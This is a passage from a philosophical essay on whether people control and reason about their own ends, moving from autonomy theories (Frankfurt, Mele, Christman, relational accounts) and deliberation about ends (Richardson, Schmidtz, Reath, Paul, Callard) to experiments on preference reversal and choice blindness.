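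Frankfurt goes further, arguing that people need such limits. Without some things they could not help caring about, they would have nothing to guide their choices, and those choices would be arbitrary. Strawson used a similar point to show that nobody can choose their whole character, but Frankfurt takes it to mean that unchosen cares make choosing possible. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disagrees, arguing that people can form cares autonomously without first discovering that they could not have cared about anything else. It defends a libertarian view, on which free will exists and is incompatible with determinism.

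### Ann and Beth

So far the account has covered how people relate to their ends, but not how they came to have them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from before birth to like their assigned place. Their second-order volitions might work perfectly. Watson concludes that brainwashing needs a different treatment from compulsion, and adds that the difficulty applies to his own theory too, since conditioning could give people values just as easily as desires.

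Alfred Mele's best-known version of the problem comes from *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how she wants to live, and puts many other things ahead of philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be more productive. When he cannot persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann. If she reflects on her new life, she endorses it as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

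Mele thinks that Ann governs her own life and that Beth, at least at first, does not. Since the two now have the same values and endorse them in the same way, the difference must lie in how they came to have those attitudes. Unlike the arguments about Plum and Ernie, the case does not rely on determinism, so someone who thinks that ordinary people are free can still find it troubling.

Frankfurt would not accept that Beth's history matters. In the 2005 lectures, he says that what counts is the effort people make now to define and manage themselves, "and not the story of how we came to be" in our situation. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made addicted. He says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same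 light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, since either switch would have turned it on.

That is a good point about responsibility. If the new Beth is rude to a student who interrupts her work, the student need not excuse her because of what the dean did. But Beth's complaint against the dean is that she had worked out how she wanted to live and he replaced her answer with someone else's. That is a separate matter from who is responsible for what she does now. Frankfurt can say that the dean wronged her, as he would have by breaking her leg, but he cannot say what most readers of the case want to say, that her new ends are less her own than the old ones were.

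The intuition weakens with time. If Beth has spent twenty years on philosophy, has taught students she is fond of and has had many chances to reconsider, it is much less clear that her devotion to it is still the dean's rather than her own. So even if history matters, what happened after she acquired the values probably matters too.

### Christman's test and an ordinary childhood

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups Mele with John Christman as philosophers who make autonomy depend partly on personal history. For Mele, people are not autonomous with respect to a value if they acquired it through a process that bypassed their ability to control their mental life, cannot now shed it, and did not arrange the process themselves. Christman puts more weight on what the person would think of the process. In *Autonomy and Personal History*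 (1991), he says that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. This holds only if nothing stopped them from reflecting properly and their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth's devotion to philosophy fails this test. She had already turned down the dean's arguments, and she would have tried to stop the brainwashers if she had noticed what they were doing. It matters which Beth does the judging, though, because the new Beth might look back and feel grateful. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks whether someone would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how they came to have it, and this seems to let her gratitude count. But he also requires that the acceptance hold up under repeated reflection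 in varied circumstances, and that the trait fit into an acceptable story of the person's life. Beth would have trouble telling such a story, because she remembers years of good reasons for living differently and cannot recall finding anything wrong with them.

The test has to allow for most ordinary upbringings, or hardly anyone's ends would count as their own. Suppose two brothers grew up on a dairy farm and both want to spend their lives farming. The elder learned to love it by following his father round the sheds from the age of four. He was too young to consent to this influence, but he is now glad of it, or at least does not mind. The younger brother finds out at thirty that his father hid a letter offering him a place at a music school and had lied to him for years by saying he had no ear for music. He may still want to farm, but he would have resisted his father's influence if he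 had known. The test counts the elder brother's end as his own and casts doubt on the younger brother's, though their father influenced both of them about equally.

This partly answers the demand for a difference between manipulators and ordinary parents. The difference is that people can usually find out what their parents did and still accept the result. Intent does not separate the two, since the father may also have hoped from the start that his elder son would take over the farm. By the same reasoning, someone whose character a scientist or a goddess had designed could have ends of their own, if they learned about the design and did not object.

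A stricter childhood is harder to judge. Suppose a woman grew up in a sect that taught that doubt is a sin, and she now approves of this upbringing. Christman can say that the sect stopped her from reflecting properly. But every family discourages some questions, so he needs a way to tell how much discouragement is too much without relying on whether he likes the result. Even the elder brother judges his upbringing by standards that came largely from his father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this as a general problem for accounts based on reflection, since whatever distorted people's desires may also have distorted their judgements about those desires.

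Philosophers who defend such accounts reply that people can question their values one at a time, relying on the others, and need not examine them all at once. For example, the elder brother's father may also have taught him to give people a fair hearing, and this may lead him to doubt his father's view that city people are idle. This would not satisfy Strawson, since the brother did not choose to value fairness either. But Christman requires only that people can reject an influence when they find it and dislike it, not that they are the original source of their ends.

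He also does not require that people be able to change whatever they accept. Most people cannot change their native language, and some cannot change their sexual orientation. The encyclopedia argues that this inability takes away their autonomy only if they feel deeply alienated from the trait. On this point, the historical view is the same as Frankfurt's.

### Grapes out of reach

Even without manipulation, people's wants can change in ways they might object to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his opinion of the grapes, but Elster is mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they cannot have. He calls this *adaptive preference formation*. Wanting something unattainable is uncomfortable, and the discomfort can remove the want without the person noticing.

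Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Someone who knows they will never be rich and sets out to enjoy a simple life is exercising managerial control. The fox is not, because his desire changes without his awareness. The two can look alike from outside, but Elster suggests ways to tell what has happened. If a person could easily have had the grapes and still did not want them, being unable to get them cannot explain why. If someone has merely adapted, they are likely to want the grapes again once they can get them. This is less likely if they have tried grapes and learned that they do not like them.

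The fox does not obviously fail Christman's test. If he saw how he had stopped wanting the grapes, he might be embarrassed, or relieved to be rid of a pointless craving. Whether he would resist the change probably depends on how much he lost by it, and losing the grapes is a small loss.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they had never known anything else. Later they began to press for improvements. Anyone who had relied on what the women said they wanted before the programme would have concluded that they did not much need clean water. Nussbaum therefore argues that governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level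 of certain capabilities, such as being able to have good health and move about safely, rather than measure justice by people's existing preferences.

Serene Khader is more careful about what such cases show. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines the preferences that should worry people as those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that developed in bad conditions and that the person would probably change in better ones. She does not infer that people with these preferences cannot govern themselves, since many are making a sensible bargain. A woman who gives her husband the best of the food may care about her own health as much as anyone does, but the family may depend on his wages and she may depend on his goodwill. An outsider who sees only that she eats last could easily conclude that she thinks she deserves less.

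Khader's point makes it harder to use these cases against accounts based on endorsement. If the woman wants to eat properly but cannot afford to, she still has that end and lacks the means to achieve it. These accounts have more trouble with people who really have stopped wanting something and approve of not wanting it.

### Standing with other people

Some philosophers conclude that self-determination depends on more than what goes on in a person's head and how it got there. They defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *relational* accounts of autonomy. On a weak version, people need others to develop the abilities that autonomy requires, which hardly anyone denies. On a stronger version, autonomy partly consists in how people stand in relation to others.

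Marina Oshana defends the stronger form in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998). One of her examples is a man who has chosen to be a slave and is content with it. He might have thought it over carefully, without anyone deceiving him, and might endorse his life wholeheartedly. Frankfurt would have to call his ends his own, and Christman might well agree. Oshana says he is not autonomous, because somebody else decides how he lives. Even a master who lets him do as he likes could stop at any time.

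This is plausible about the slave's life, but less so about his ends. A prisoner can keep convictions that her guards want to change, and few people would deny that they are hers. Oshana's account concerns whether people have authority over how they live, and someone who lacks that authority may still be clear about what they want. Self-determination seems to require both authority over one's life and ends of one's own to govern it by.

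In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Andrea Westlund holds that autonomy depends on a person's attitude toward others, specifically a readiness to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She discusses a wife who defers to her husband about everything. If a friend asks why she lives this way, she can only repeat what he thinks and can't engage with the question of what she thinks herself. She fails Westlund's test even if she defers wholeheartedly. Another woman might also defer to her husband but be prepared to explain, in her own voice, why she believes a wife should. Westlund counts her as autonomous, whatever anyone thinks of her reasons. Beth would probably pass too after the brainwashing, since she could defend her devotion to philosophy as well as Ann could, so the test doesn't make a person's history irrelevant.

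Other relational accounts say that people need to trust themselves and to be recognised by others as capable of deciding for themselves. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties. Some runaway slaves fought for their freedom when nearly everyone around them denied that they were fit to have it, so people can evidently trust themselves without this recognition. And a brash teenager may have plenty of self-trust but very poor judgement. The example of the runaway slaves suggests that recognition helps self-determination but is not part of it.

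Critics also have a more practical worry that the stronger accounts make paternalism easier to justify. Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good, and the usual objection is that it fails to respect their autonomy. If a theory says that women who have taken on oppressive values are not autonomous, that objection no longer seems to protect them. Officials and aid workers would then have the most license to overrule people who have had others make their decisions for years. Critics add that such a theory is not neutral about how to live, because it calls lives "autonomous" only if the theorist approves of them.

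Defenders have several replies. Nussbaum says that governments should give people capabilities and let them decide whether to use them, so someone with enough food can still choose to fast. Khader thinks it is a mistake to treat deprived people's preferences as a sign that they cannot govern themselves. She recommends that aid workers work out with them what would make their lives better, since they often know things about their situation that outsiders don't. The encyclopedia itself holds that anyone who can still consider their options and choose is entitled to be treated as autonomous, even if outside pressure has affected the choice. Overruling such a person may sometimes be justified, but it is always somewhat disrespectful.

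The two sides may also want the concept of autonomy for different purposes. According to the encyclopedia, Khader and the philosopher McGill argue that those who build social conditions into autonomy often want a concept that helps describe and end oppression, while their opponents want one that people with different values, including the victims of oppression, could accept. A theory could be good for describing and ending oppression and still be a bad guide to when anybody may interfere.

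Oshana's slave is a good test of this. Her account gives nobody a reason to take charge of him. It implies that his master should lose the power to command him, after which he can go on doing the same work for wages if he likes. The charge of paternalism is harder to avoid if he then asks to sell himself back. A law that refuses to recognise the sale overrides what he wants, and John Stuart Mill, who opposed nearly all interference with people for their own good, thought the law should refuse.

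## The view that people can reason about their ends

The woman's teacher taught her to value winning for its own sake, and Hume would say that no reasoning could show her that this end is a mistake. Philosophers who disagree with him mostly start from the kind of thinking people already do, for example when they choose a career or work out how to bring up a child. They argue that this thinking can change what people want for its own sake, and that people can do it well or badly. They rarely claim that there is a list of correct ends she could consult.

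### What would count as success

Translators usually have Aristotle say that people deliberate about means, but his Greek phrase is closer to "things toward the end". David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), points out that this could cover both what causes an end, as a drug causes relief from pain, and what constitutes it, as going for a run constitutes exercise. If Aristotle meant both, he thought people can deliberate about what an end consists of. Aurel Kolnai had already defended deliberation about ends in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, since working out what causes what is ordinary factual thinking.

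When an end is too vague to act on, people need to think about what it consists of. Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers were meant to sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until their seat arrived, with no changes or stops. Someone stuck in traffic might call this a great idea and say France should build it, but Millgram asks "build what?", because nobody could ask a supplier to bid for a part until somebody had decided what the system was.

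Wanting a good marriage or a worthwhile job is often like wanting Aramis. It differs from wanting to be in Prague, an example from Jagannathan's dissertation on Aristotle. Someone who only wants to be in Prague will take any route that gets them there, and would even buy a ticket to Warsaw if that somehow reliably produced a ticket to Prague. A final end such as acting well limits what can count as a way of achieving it.

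Daniela Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, takes Aristotle at his word when he denies that people deliberate about ends. If "things toward the end" includes the question of what the end is, she argues, then "deliberating about the end" has no meaning left. She also notes that when Aristotle investigates happiness himself, he uses verbs such as "consider", "examine" and "define", and never the verb for deliberating. On her reading, deliberation is the kind of reasoning that leads to a choice about something within a person's power. People cannot choose their ends, because nature sets them, but they can still think about what those ends involve. Even if Wiggins is wrong about Aristotle, this reading leaves most of his own philosophical position intact.

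Schmidtz raises a different doubt, that someone can think about what would count as achieving an end without ever questioning the end, just as a man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. This is true of ties, because choosing one doesn't change the aim of wearing a suit, but it is less clear for vague ends. A father who decides that being a good parent does not require his son to go to university will aim at something different from then on.

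### Making an end more definite

Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, gives the fullest account of this process, which he calls specification. It depends on the idea that ends are not usually "absolute", meaning that they need not apply to every possible act. If a woman's end of being a good parent absolutely required her to be at home every evening, any job that involved travel would conflict with it, and she would have to give one up. Since most ends hold only in general, people can say more exactly what an end involves when a difficult case comes up.

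Specifying an end means adding details about what, when, where, how or for whom. Whatever meets the more definite end must also meet the original one, and the details must be relevant to the point of the original. "Be a good parent on days when the stock market rises" is more definite than "be a good parent", but nobody would accept it as a version of the same aim. Richardson presents specification as an alternative to applying a rule, which works only if the rule already covers the case, and to finding means, which works only if the end is already definite.

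Suppose an engineer with a seven-year-old daughter gets the chance to lead the construction of a bridge three hundred miles away. The job would take her away from home four nights a week for eighteen months. She wants to be a good parent and to do good engineering, each for its own sake, and until now the two have not clashed.

She might begin by asking why the job seems incompatible with being a good parent. She realises she has been assuming that good parents are at home every evening, because her own mother was. But she valued her mother for knowing who her friends were and noticing when something was wrong. So she specifies the end as knowing what is going on in her daughter's life and being there when her daughter needs her. Then she does the same for her work, and finds that she wants to design bridges and see them go up, but has no great wish to manage a building site. With both ends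 more definite, she sees that she might satisfy both by leading the design from home and spending one night a week at the site. If the firm refuses, she still has a conflict, but she understands better what she would be giving up.

She also has to test the new version of her end against the other things she cares about and believes. A friend's father was a fisherman who was often away for weeks, and everyone agrees that he was a good father. He would count as a bad one under the old version, but the new version explains why he was a good one. However, her plan leaves her husband in charge on the nights she is away, and she wants the marriage to be fair, so she may have to change the plan again. She could have removed the conflict by deciding that a good parent is one who earns enough to pay for a good school. That specification would be convenient, but it fails the test, because she knows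 a man who did just that and does not think he succeeded. His children hardly speak to him.

Richardson's *Moral Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a way to "prune and adjust" until a person's commitments support one another better. A person may correct a judgement about a particular case to fit a general principle, or revise the principle to fit the case. The entry contrasts this with the view of John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. That view leads to a single supreme principle, which for Mill was utility. The engineer has no such principle and no scale on which to weigh evenings against bridges, so she changes what she is comparing until she can see what to do.

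The weakness of testing for fit is that people can also achieve it by dropping whatever does not fit. A man who gives up his friends, his hobbies and his interest in his children can easily make his remaining ends agree with his job. Richardson's answer is that people can reconsider how much coherence they want. Nobody has to accept a narrow life just because it is consistent, but the man can still pass the test without admitting that anything has gone wrong.

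Richardson's example is a student, Charlene, who has always wanted to be surgeon-general, the chief public health officer of the United States. She learns that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have any chance of getting into medical school, and refuses. She then realises that she does not want the respect of people who would have cheated, and that her marks were better in history and philosophy anyway, so she decides to become a lawyer. Jagannathan finds this analysis attractive in some ways, but objects that Charlene's reasoning is not deliberation in Aristotle's sense, because she had already made up her mind about cheating and her new plan is not yet a decision to do anything in particular. Despite this objection, the example can still explain how a person's ends change for reasons. But Charlene had wanted a fulfilling career all along, and specification does not explain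 how someone with no such plans could get started.

### Ends that consist in acquiring ends

Schmidtz tries to explain this by adding a fourth kind of end to the three he illustrates with a two-mile run. A teenager called Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career, and so wants the goals that come with one. Eventually she decides on surgery, and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Choosing a subject at university or looking for someone to marry can be a maieutic end too.

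Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so surgery need not be only a means for Kate, even if she chose it in order to have a career. He may have developed a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it does not follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she has achieved her goal of settling on a career, so she cannot still be working towards it. She can go on valuing having a career, as Schmidtz values his car without having to pursue it.

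If surgery were only a means to, say, prestige, Kate would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. A maieutic end, by contrast, has to disappear for the new end to take its place, and it comes back only if she grows tired of surgery and longs for something else.

Kate's goal is to settle on a career, but any career would achieve that, so she needs another way to choose. Schmidtz thinks that people also have a broader aim of finding things to live for, and that ends can serve this aim more or less well. For example, Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends call her playing intolerable, and she is unlikely ever to feel she is good at it. People also want ends that are hard enough to absorb them without being overwhelming, so hardly anyone would build model ships if a ship took only a moment to assemble. Ending world hunger matters more than coaching a children's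 football team, but coaching may give a person more to live for. Schmidtz offers these as things to look out for and says there is no recipe for choosing ends.

Hieronymi's work raises a difficulty here. Kate has a reason to want a vocation, because having one would be good for her, but that reason has no bearing on whether surgery is worth caring about, so it should not be able to make her care about it. Schmidtz can accept this, because he does not think that choosing an end is usually a simple act of will. People want someone to love, for example, but they come to love a particular person by spending time with them. Similarly, Kate applies to medical school at eighteen in the hope of growing into the work. This is managerial control over her ends, guided by reasoning about which of them are likely to suit her.

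### Setting an end and sticking to it

In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Andrews Reath gives a larger role to the act of choosing. He draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought the capacity to set ends is part of what makes people rational. Reath focuses on ends that reason permits but does not require, such as improving one's Italian, writing a book or having children. He thinks setting such an end has two parts, evaluating it and committing to it.

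Reath relies on the philosopher Thomas Hill to explain how people evaluate ends. Someone thinking seriously about an end wants to know whether it is worth pursuing, and they can't learn that from how strongly they desire it. They have to be able to justify the end to themselves, now and later, and to be satisfied with the person they would become by pursuing it. Reath adds that they should give some weight to other people's opinions, because people can appreciate a worthwhile end even when it would not suit them personally.

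Reath thinks that something becomes a good reason for an end only by passing this kind of scrutiny. Philosophers known as rational intuitionists think that some ends are worthwhile already, and that scrutiny only helps people notice which. They ask why anyone should be satisfied with one choice rather than another if nothing is worthwhile beforehand. Reath replies that an end first attracts people because of their interests, and that scrutiny gives them a standard for correcting that first impression. He admits that defending this fully would be "a tall order". He also admits that a criminal might pass, if his crimes displayed skill and courage that others could recognise. Reath would condemn the criminal on moral grounds, but the example suggests that the test itself rules out fairly little.

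Commitment comes after evaluation, and Reath compares it to making a law. Drivers have good reasons to get their cars inspected, such as safety. A law requiring yearly inspections gives them a further reason, which does not depend on the merits of inspections and rules out cost as an excuse. Similarly, a man who decides to improve his Italian already had reasons to do so. Once he commits himself, being tired on a Tuesday evening is no longer reason enough to miss the class. If he stops enjoying Italian, he has a reason to give it up altogether, but not to keep the end and skip the classes. Unlike love in Frankfurt's sense, the commitment lasts only until he withdraws it.

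*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) sets out the main worry about such views, known as *bootstrapping*. If having an end gave people a reason to take the means to it, they could create reasons just by adopting an end, even for things they had no reason to do. A man who resolved to insult his neighbour every morning would then have a reason to get up early. Reath thinks he avoids this because committing to an end doesn't add to its merits. Commitment only requires people to act on the end or drop it, and the man can meet that requirement by dropping his resolution.

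The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and argues that people can sometimes give themselves new reasons by committing to an option. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra five hundred pounds a year for the lawyer should make law the better choice, but in many such cases it would not. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang says the woman can then give herself a new reason to choose philosophy by committing to it. She can do this only when her other reasons do not settle the choice, so Chang's view does not let the rude neighbour make insults worthwhile.

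Schmidtz describes the same situation more cautiously. A man who needs a car and cannot decide between two of them will reach a point where buying either is better than waiting. This explains why it is rational to pick one, without implying that picking it creates a reason to prefer it. Chang's view has an advantage in explaining why the woman later turns down legal work that is still on a par with philosophy, and why she feels that she is being true to something. But Reath can explain that too, because a commitment that keeps philosophy on her agenda would also rule out reopening the question whenever a law firm offered her work.

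### Ends that people do not yet understand

To apply Hill's test, people must predict whether they will later be satisfied with what an end makes of them. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know this for some of their most important choices. The standard way to choose rationally under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul points out that people sometimes cannot supply the values, because some experiences teach them what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also change what they care about. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child, which is the most discussed.

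A couple without children may care a great deal about travel and quiet mornings. If they have a child, they may come to care about the child far more. Judging parenthood by their present preferences would ignore the preferences they would have as parents, but they do not know what those would be or how strongly they would hold them. They can learn from friends and surveys how other parents feel, but not how they would feel themselves. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become. They can know this now, but it is very different from judging that parenthood would be good.

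Even if the couple could foresee being satisfied, that might tell them little about whether their choice was a good one. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important, partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else. He is as satisfied as he can be, but with a different life he might have been capable of more. Schmidtz thinks this is a fair criticism of the grand master's choice, but doubts that forcing him to give up chess would help. People tend to grow into the choices they make for themselves in a way that they don't when others choose for them.

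In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that Paul makes these changes look too sudden. People usually acquire a new value by working at it over years. Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. It is not quite true that the student listens to a symphony for the sake of the music, since she does not yet hear much in it, but saying that she listens for the sake of her grade leaves out what she is trying to do. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a reason she does not fully have yet. To keep going, the student may rely on motives she already has, such as pleasing her teacher, but she regards them as stand-ins for something better.

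According to Callard, the student's partial grasp of music's value is enough to guide her. If she notices that she only enjoys being seen at concerts, she can regard that as a failure. Learning to value music is then rational in roughly the way learning physics is. A beginner cannot say what an expert knows, but can tell there is more to learn and often recognises progress. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they think they already understand, such as money.

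This answer works well for music, which people can take up gradually and give up if it disappoints them. It works less well for parenthood. The couple can look after a niece for a weekend and talk to their friends, and Callard would count this as part of aspiring to be parents, but eventually they have to make a decision they cannot reverse. Acting on a partial grasp of a value is also risky. A new member of a sect may say, too, that he does not understand the teaching yet but will in time, and may treat each of his doubts as a sign of how far he has to go. He may be unable to tell whether he is learning to see a value or losing the ability to see that there isn't one. Being able to talk with people who have left probably helps.

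### What a follower of Hume can still say

In each of these examples, the person already wants something. The engineer wants to be a good parent, Charlene wants a fulfilling career, and the music student wants to become someone who loves music. A follower of Hume can therefore say that reasoning has only helped them get or understand what they already wanted.

Christoph Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, shows how much such a view can accommodate. He agrees with Hume that ends themselves cannot be more or less rational, but he holds that, roughly, people desire whatever would please them if they pictured it fully and vividly. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap is not thinking about his children, but he still wants them to be happy, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he had it. On this account, people can easily be wrong about their own desires. Fehige could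 say that the engineer never wanted to be at home every evening for its own sake, and found this out when she thought about her mother.

Richardson grants that someone could admit that people deliberate about ends and still deny that the changes they make are rational. *Ultimate ends*, another chapter of the same book, also addresses the suspicion that his argument is circular because the people in his examples start out with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments.

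Schmidtz accepts that people have to start from something they did not choose, but denies that it must remain the foundation of everything else. For example, people instinctively want to stay alive, but that wish tends to weaken if they have nothing to live for, so it gives them a reason to find other ends. Pursuing those ends then gives them a new reason to survive, so each end, including survival, has a justification. Schmidtz says a starting point can be like a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. He concedes that the argument does not apply to someone with no wish to live, unless another desire, such as to be happy or to avoid boredom, can play the same role.

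The circle of reasons proves less than it appears to. A man who lives for a feud with his cousins also has something to live for, and surviving lets him carry it on, so his ends support each other as well as Kate's do. Schmidtz could say that the feud gives him less to live for than another life would, as with the grand master, but that depends on facts about the man, and it might not be true of him.

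Reath's reply to Hume's followers is better on one point. Almost everyone agrees that some desires give people no reason to act. If only "corrected" desires count, then the correction determines which ones do, and correcting desires is a kind of reasoning. Fehige could answer that correction consists only of getting the facts straight and seeing what still appeals. But the engineer did more than this when she refused to define good parenting by school fees. She had the facts, and the definition would have suited her well, but she rejected it because it was wrong about a case.

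Someone whose ends are terrible but consistent is a harder problem. If a man really had the preference in Hume's example of the scratched finger, and it conflicted with nothing else he cared about, specification would not change his mind. Realists about reasons can still say that he is mistaken, because they hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do which do not depend on anyone's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that realists have more trouble than some of their rivals in explaining how judgements about these facts lead people to form intentions. The man might keep his preference if he does not care about the facts.

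### Control without a first choice

Few people are as single-minded as that, and the woman who learned to value winning probably isn't. Suppose she notices that she is glad when her nephew beats her at cards, and that an old friend has stopped playing tennis with her. She asks herself what she likes about winning and decides it is mostly the feeling of having mastered something difficult. She starts playing against better players. She loses most of the time, and after a year she minds losing much less.

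She did not choose to be fond of her nephew or to dislike losing friends, so Strawson's regress applies to her as it does to everyone. But she used some of her ends to question another, and could have questioned those in turn. She has evaluative control to the extent that her view of winning changed because she reconsidered what was good in it. The year of losing to better players is closer to managerial control. Her case also differs from Beth's because she did the rethinking herself.

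People have this kind of control to different degrees. Someone who cares about many things will more often find that an end clashes with something else they care about, and a vague end leaves more room for rethinking than a craving does. Circumstances matter too. Schmidtz observes that people who struggle to feed their children have no time to ask what they are living for. If everything the woman cared about had come from the same teacher, who had also picked her friends, she would have had much less to weigh against winning.

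## What experiments show about people's power over their own wants

The woman who became less bothered by losing had to know what she wanted before she could question it, and then had to change it by her own efforts. Psychologists have tested both abilities. Doctors have also recorded cases in which an electrode or a drug changed what someone wanted. Very little of this research measures final ends. Most of it measures passing preferences, personality traits or cravings, because people can rate these on a questionnaire and again a few weeks later.

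### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small win, for example a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a smaller chance of a larger win, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. These two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. Later the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

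Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When they choose between two bets, they give the odds more weight.

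The result has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again in 1973 among gamblers playing with their own money at a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to show that it came from careless methods, such as offering no real stakes, and still found it. Slovic later argued, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that how they form it depends on the question.

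If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the students controlled their preference between the bets, because they did not have a settled one. But they could acquire one. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who reversed their preferences, selling them one bet, swapping it for the other and buying that one back for less than they had paid. After a few rounds, most of the reversals stopped. The students' ends were probably never in doubt, since nearly everyone in these experiments wanted more money and a bet was only a means of getting it. A student may rank two gambles inconsistently and still be quite sure of other ends, such as becoming a doctor.

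### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people know what they chose a few seconds earlier. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of those six, the experimenter used a hidden card to secretly hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

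Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when suspicions they mentioned in an interview afterwards were included. They did somewhat better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were very different. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had actually chosen, mentioning her smile while they held a picture of someone solemn. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

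This is awkward for any test that uses people's reasons to judge whether an end is their own. Westlund, for example, asks whether people are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them, and these participants readily answered for photographs they had turned down. Westlund could reply that her test is about what people are prepared to stand behind now, which need not match what they did a minute ago. That seems right, but then a good answer is poor evidence of how a person came to want something.

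However, the participants may have noticed more swaps than they mentioned, as Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program showed them the wrong picture eight times. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the swaps, the participants looked at a sheet of all thirty pairs and picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones, with very few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened when a wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing.

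Ten people who had mentioned none of the swaps later identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. Other participants did not report some swaps because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. In a second experiment, which used women's faces as the original study had, Grassi and colleagues again found that people noticed swaps without reporting them.

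This does not fully explain the 2005 result. Participants in that study could also report the swaps in an interview, and still reported few of them. The swaps were done with a skilled magic trick, and there were only three to notice instead of eight. But the newer experiments make it risky to assume that people who said nothing had not noticed. Some who defended the wrong photograph were probably being polite, or did not care much which stranger was prettier.

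### When the false answer sticks

Choice blindness matters more to self-determination if it changes what people later want, and some experiments suggest that it does. Taya, Gupta and colleagues report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people in earlier experiments liked a rejected option more within seconds of being told they had chosen it. People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues found in *The right face at the wrong place* (2024) that when an incorrect action led people to an outcome they had wanted, they confidently rejected it, and that this changed their later preferences.

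Political and moral opinions are closer to a person's ends than faces are. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* used a similar trick on a survey about moral questions, and many participants then defended the opposite of what they had just said. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly altered some of the replies to put each voter in the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain their views. The voters noticed at most 22 per cent of the altered replies. When the researchers totalled the survey answers and asked again about the election, nearly half of the voters were open to voting for the other side, far more than ordinary polls had suggested.

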